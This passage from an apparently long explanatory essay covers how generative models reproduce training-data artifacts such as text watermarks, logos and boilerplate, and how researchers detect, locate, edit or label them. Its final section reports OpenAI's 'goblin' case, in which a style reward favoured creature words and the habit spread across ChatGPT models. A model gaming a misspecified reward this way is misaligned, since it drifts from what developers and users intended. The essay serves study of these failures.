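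With four training steps on the watermarked questions, or 0.04% of the training, the false-alarm probability was about 2 in a million for the largest set of questions, 1 in 1,000 for the middle-sized set, and 6% for the smallest, which is too high to prove anything. With 16 steps, the evidence was very strong for all three sets. This is a much smaller share of the training than in the fine-tuning experiments, but the tester had both the model and the exact questions, and the watermark was stronger.

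A weaker watermark can leave no detectable trace. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) repeated watermarked test questions four times in 2 billion tokens of training data, with a watermark strength of δ = 2 instead of 4. The test for an inherited watermark found nothing, but the paper's own competing method detected the questions.

Larger models seem to need fewer repetitions. In the 2025 experiments by Sander and colleagues, a model with 1 billion parameters needed 4 exposures to reach a false-alarm probability of about 1 in 100,000, while one with 360 million needed 8 and one with 135 million needed 16. But in the earlier fine-tuning experiments, models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters gave nearly the same result.

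These findings make it unlikely that inherited marks are limited to small models, but they don't provide a threshold for the largest ones. None of the models these researchers trained from scratch on marked text had more than 1.3 billion parameters, and large developers train on far more than 10 billion tokens. A mark should be easier to learn for a model with more parameters, but each copy makes up a smaller part of what the model learns when there is more data.

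### Why pictures and text give different results

Liu and colleagues' image models reproduced the mark about as often as it appeared in their training data. The language models reproduced their watermark much more weakly. In the 2025 experiments, up to 80% of the tokens in the watermarked questions were green, compared with 50% by chance. After 16 exposures, 53% of the model's predictions on one set of questions were green, so the model reproduced roughly a tenth of the excess over chance.

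Much of the difference probably comes from how often each pattern repeats in the training data. Every marked picture in Liu and colleagues' data contains the same hidden pattern, so each one helps the model learn it. The text watermark has a separate green list for every pair of preceding tokens. Llama's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion pairs, and the 14 million tokens of fine-tuning text can contain at most 1.4% of them. The model has to learn each list separately from very few examples.

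Meintz and colleagues' experiments support this explanation. They used autoregressive image models, which produce a picture token by token, with green lists of picture tokens. The detector found the watermark in 90% to 97% of the first model's pictures but only 29% to 38% of the second's, so a green list transferred poorly in pictures too. Part of the loss comes from the detector, which has to turn a finished picture back into tokens. For one family of models, it recovers only about two thirds of them correctly.

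A copyright trap is a single fixed pattern, like a logo, but it is extremely rare in the training data. A 100-token trap that appears 2,000 times during training accounts for one in every 15 million of CroissantLLM's training tokens. Even a model that matched the frequencies in its data perfectly would almost never write the trap without a prompt.

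## Whether a model can tell an artifact from content

Researchers who plant a mark in training data know which part is the mark, but training does not give the model that knowledge. There is a short argument that no model could work out from its data alone what to leave out.

### The argument from identical data

A model trained only to match its data has no other source of information, and the same data can serve opposite purposes. Suppose two developers train on the same million stock previews with the same objective. One wants clean photographs for brochures, and the other wants realistic previews, with logos, to train a watermark detector like LAION's. Both end up with the same model, apart from random variation. The model draws the logo about as often as the logo appears in the data, which suits only the second developer.

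A rule that removes overlaid text during training would suit only the first. No procedure that relies on the data alone can suit both, so the decision about what to leave out has to come from outside the data.

Rules for separating artifacts from content are harder to write when the data are mixed. Designers want text over the photograph on a film poster, but most people don't want it on a stock preview. A program could try to tell the two apart by how often the text or logo is repeated, since a film's title appears only on that film's posters while a stock logo appears on millions of pictures. But it could mistake a studio's logo for an artifact, because that logo also appears on many posters.

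Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, makes a similar point about image classifiers. Researchers tend to sort the patterns a network learns into signal and noise. Buckner adds a third category, artifacts, which can help with prediction as signal does but which people don't necessarily want to track. Whether a pattern is an artifact depends on the purpose. Lens flares, the streaks that bright light leaves on a photograph, are usually a fault, but the director J.J. Abrams wanted them in *Star Trek* and reportedly added some by computer.

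The argument is only about what a model should leave out, so a model may still be able to tell a logo from the scene behind it.

### The disentanglement theorem

A well-known theorem seems to show that a model cannot tell an artifact from content without further assumptions. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that no method can find a disentangled representation for arbitrary data without such assumptions. In a disentangled representation, each number in a model's internal description of a picture corresponds to one factor, such as an object's position or color.

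Suppose two or more independent, continuous factors z determine a picture. The theorem says that there are infinitely many ways to mix them into new factors f(z), each of which depends on all the old ones, without changing their overall distribution. For example, let z₁ be the brightness of the scene and z₂ the opacity of a logo, both rescaled to follow independent standard normal distributions. Now define

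u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The variables u₁ and u₂ are also independent and standard normal. A generator that starts from them can convert them back to brightness and opacity and then draw exactly the same pictures. It is therefore impossible to tell from the pictures which pair is the real one, and a method that separates brightness from opacity has failed to separate u₁ from u₂. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that even an infinite amount of data would not help.

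The theorem shows that the data don't determine how to separate factors, whereas the argument from identical data is that they don't determine which factor to drop. Even a model that represented the logo's opacity as a separate number would have to draw logos to match its data. The argument therefore holds without the theorem, even for data whose factors are easy to separate.

The theorem also does not strictly cover watermarks. It assumes independent factors that vary continuously, whereas a watermark is usually either present or absent and often appears with particular subjects. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent factors but did not prove one.

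They also stress that separation may work in practice, because real data have structure that a method can exploit. One example is a logo that keeps its shape across a million different scenes. *SEDiT* (2026) notes that subtitles also behave in a stable, structured way over time, while the background changes irregularly.

But a scoreboard or a news banner is stable too, so programs that erase subtitles need examples of the task. *CLEAR* (2026) describes one such program, trained on more than 160,000 pairs of clips, which presumably show the same scene with and without subtitles. The program in *SEDiT* was trained only to erase subtitles, so its output hardly changed when the instruction mentioned a watermark instead or was left empty.

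The experiments by Locatello and colleagues are a closer parallel than their theorem. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven collections of simple pictures, using six methods, six settings for each method, and 50 random starting points for each setting. The settings and the starting point seemed to matter more than the method. Some models separated the factors well, but the researchers could not identify those models without labels for the true factors.

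### Representations of the mark inside the model

One objection to the argument is that a model may represent an artifact separately from content even while reproducing both. If so, it would reproduce the artifact only because nothing leads it to leave the artifact out.

The best evidence on this question comes from an experiment by Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*. They studied a GAN, an older kind of image generator, trained on photographs of churches. It sometimes added text that resembled a stock watermark to the middle or bottom of a picture. The researchers marked this text by hand in ten generated pictures and found the units in the network whose activity best matched the marked areas. They then switched off 30 or 60 of these units. The table shows how many watermarks remained in 1,000 pictures.

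| Version of the model | Middle | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64 | 26 |
| 30 units switched off | 0 | 6 |
| 60 units switched off | 0 | 4 |
| One layer edited | 0 | 0 |

Switching off 60 units also began to change the churches. The edit in the last row was more precise. Bau and colleagues treated one layer of the network as a memory that looks up what to draw. At each location, the layer receives a list of features k, the key, and multiplies it by its weights W to get the pattern to draw there. They changed the weights to

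W_new = W + Λdᵀ, where d = C⁻¹k*

Here k* is the key at the watermark's location, and C records how features vary together across ordinary pictures. Λ is chosen so that the layer outputs a clean pattern for k*, copied from a picture in which switching off units had removed the watermark. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ(dᵀk), which is small unless k has the same unusual features as k*. The edit therefore affects the watermark much more than the church.

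This network had clearly learned the watermark as something largely separate from churches, but it still drew 90 watermarks in 1,000 pictures. People had to point out the unwanted text before they could remove it. *On the Units of GANs (Extended Abstract)* (2019) describes people doing the same for visual glitches, which are generation faults rather than copied marks. A person needed about ten minutes to find 20 units out of 512 that caused the glitches. When the researchers switched these units off, people preferred the resulting pictures 79% of the time, compared with 51% for random units.

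A network's categories may also differ from the ones people care about. *B-cos Networks* (2022) describes an image classifier with a "watermark neuron". The researchers inspected the 500 pictures that activated it most and found that it responded to text within the scene as well as text laid over the picture. Removing such a unit from a generator might remove shop signs as well as watermarks.

Newer image generators also handle text in a small part of the network. In *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, Staniszewski, Cywiński and Boenisch (2025) copied internal activity from one run of a model to another and checked whether the text in the picture changed. In SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and DeepFloyd IF, less than 1% of the weights, all in attention layers, influenced the text. The study looked at text that users want, though, and the same layers may not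 produce a watermark that nobody mentioned in the prompt.

Other researchers break a layer's activity down into simpler features. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *One-Step is Enough*, did this for SDXL Turbo, a fast version of SDXL, and found features that people can interpret and use to change the picture. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) uses a transcoder, a small network that learns to imitate one part of the generator. It turns the input x into a long list of features z, and then turns these into an estimate ŷ of that part's output y:

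z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or positive. The training loss is

‖ŷ − y‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term keeps the imitation accurate, and the second keeps most features at zero. The second term favors descriptions that use few features at once, which is the kind of assumption Locatello and colleagues say separation requires. The user has to name the concept to remove, because neither term identifies unwanted features. The method then links that concept to the words for it in a prompt. This is a problem for watermarks, which usually appear without any such words.

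The same difficulty arises in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025), which looks for features in Stable Diffusion's text encoder. That encoder processes only the prompt, so it is unlikely to represent a logo that the prompt does not mention.

No published work seems to isolate a watermark feature in a current diffusion model. AnimateDiff's removable adapter shows that a logo can be confined to a small set of weights, but only because its developers set up the training that way. Even so, large generators can place logos on entirely new scenes, so it would be surprising if they had no separate representation of them. The objection is probably right about what models can represent, but the argument's conclusion still holds because someone has to decide that the logo should be removed.

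### Knowing what people dislike

A second objection is that large models also learn what people think of artifacts. The web contains many complaints about watermarks and cookie notices, so the training data do include information about what most people want.

A language model can learn to tell an artifact from content without applying the distinction to its own output. It may well complete the sentence "Cookie notices are" with "annoying", but it may still write a cookie notice when it continues a page after the last paragraph of an article. Training fits both predictions to the data, and the objective doesn't require one to influence the other.

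A model that can tell an artifact from content applies that distinction to its output when someone asks it to and it has learned to act on such requests. GPT-4o mini, for example, could label low-quality lines for Henriksson and colleagues because its developers had trained it to follow instructions. A request alone is not enough, as LTX-2.3's unwanted subtitles show.

What a particular developer wants can also differ from general opinion. Most people dislike watermarks, but a developer who needs examples to train a watermark detector has good reason to keep them. The developer could tell an instruction-following model to keep them, but the intention would again come from outside the training data.

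### Labels for the source of a text

Developers can also provide some of the missing information during training by labelling each text with its source. SDXL's crop labels do something similar for pictures.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) tested such labels with invented biographies. Each gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. A program chose these facts at random, so the researchers could calculate how many bits of knowledge a model had stored.

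One eighth of the training text consisted of useful biographies, each repeated 100 times in varied wording. The other seven eighths consisted of junk biographies of people drawn from a pool of 100 million, and almost none appeared often enough for the model to learn. In some versions, Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token in front of every useful biography. The table shows how much useful knowledge the models stored, compared with a model that saw each useful biography 100 times and no junk.

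| Training data | Times each useful biography appeared | Useful knowledge stored |
|---|---|---|
| No junk | 100 | 100% |
| With junk | 100 | as little as 5% |
| With junk | 300 | 33% |
| With junk | 600 | 67% |
| With junk | 1,000 | 77% |
| With junk, useful text labelled | 100 | 50% |
| With junk, useful text labelled | 300 | 100% |

The token placed before useful text had no meaning at first, and the model had to learn from the data that the text after it was worth storing. Labelling every piece of junk instead also worked. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that web addresses could serve the same purpose in real training data, and that models would learn on their own which sites are rich in knowledge.

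In this experiment, however, useful text is text that recurs, so a cookie notice that appears on a million pages would also count as useful. In another test, the junk consisted of the same 1,000 biographies repeated many times, and the model stored as much useful knowledge as it did without junk. This fits Hernandez and colleagues' results on repeated data. The model would presumably also reproduce the repeated biographies, but the experiment measured only how much knowledge the junk displaces, not how often the junk appears in the output.

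Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested labels on real web pages. For the first 90% of training, they put each page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text, and the model had to predict only the text. For the last 10%, they left the names out so that the model would also work without them.

A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests. An ordinary model averaged 55.7% on the same amount of data and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. Gao and colleagues trained each version only once, so a one-point difference is not strong evidence by itself, but they found improvements with four model sizes and three training sets.

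Meaningless labels worked just as well. When Gao and colleagues replaced every domain name with a random string, the average was again 56.7%. The labels apparently help by showing the model which pages belong together, and don't need to indicate which pages are good.

The person who writes the prompt can make that choice later. The labelled model scored 60.9% on a test of common sense when the address of a trivia site, factmonster.com, came before the questions, compared with 53.6% with the address of the message board 4chan and 54.7% with no address. An address invented by Gao and colleagues, factquizmaster.com, also helped on some questions. Starting with Wikipedia's address made the model's text less toxic.

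A domain name cannot distinguish an article from the boilerplate around it, because both come from the same site. A model prompted with Wikipedia's address might write better prose and still add "edit source". To target boilerplate, developers would have to label individual lines, for example with the scores from Henriksson and colleagues' classifier. Neither study tested this.

Models can also come to depend on labels. When Gao and colleagues kept the domain names until the end of training and then tested without them, the average fell to 50.3%. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that, on text generated from artificial grammars, models trained with labels were worse at identifying the kind of text from a short prompt but caught up when the prompt was longer.

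### Human feedback and OpenAI's goblins

Labels can also express a preference directly. Gao and colleagues mention earlier work in which Korbak and colleagues put a quality score before each training text so that users could later request high-scoring text. Feedback training goes further and changes the model itself to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores come from people or from a reward model that predicts their judgments.

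Feedback therefore supplies some of the intention that the original data lack, as preference training did for LTX-2.3's subtitles. But it does so through examples, and the same examples can fit different intentions. Buckner discusses the philosopher Nelson Goodman's classic version of this problem. Every emerald examined so far is green, but it is also "grue", which means green before some future date and blue afterward. The observations fit both descriptions, so they cannot by themselves justify the prediction that later emeralds will be green. Similarly, if the playful answers that earn high scores often mention goblins, the scores fit both a preference for playfulness and a preference for goblins.

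This seems to have happened at OpenAI. The company's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, after the release of GPT-5.1. OpenAI later found that the words were concentrated in "Nerdy", an optional personality whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of goblin mentions, which works out to about 78 times as many mentions per answer as in the rest of ChatGPT's answers.

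OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with these words.

Even a small bonus can have a large effect. In a common form of feedback training, a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, and the ideal result is

p_new(answer) ∝ p_old(answer) × exp(reward / β)

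where β sets the strength of the penalty. If mentioning a goblin adds b to the reward and makes no other difference, then

new odds of a goblin = e^(b/β) × old odds

This has the same form as the formula for the text watermark. If b/β is 3, for example, a word that appeared in one answer in 1,000 then appears in about one in 50.

The reward applied only to Nerdy answers, but as goblins became more common in those answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy answers to the others. A common cause could also explain the parallel rise, but the company found a likely way for the habit to spread. It had reused its models' answers as fine-tuning examples, and the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Later models could then learn the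 goblins like any other artifact, by matching their training data.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored goblins, and filtered training data containing creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, not to mention goblins and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's question. The instruction, quoted in PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI*, begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons".

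The search for other overused creatures also turned up frogs, but most of those turned out to be legitimate.
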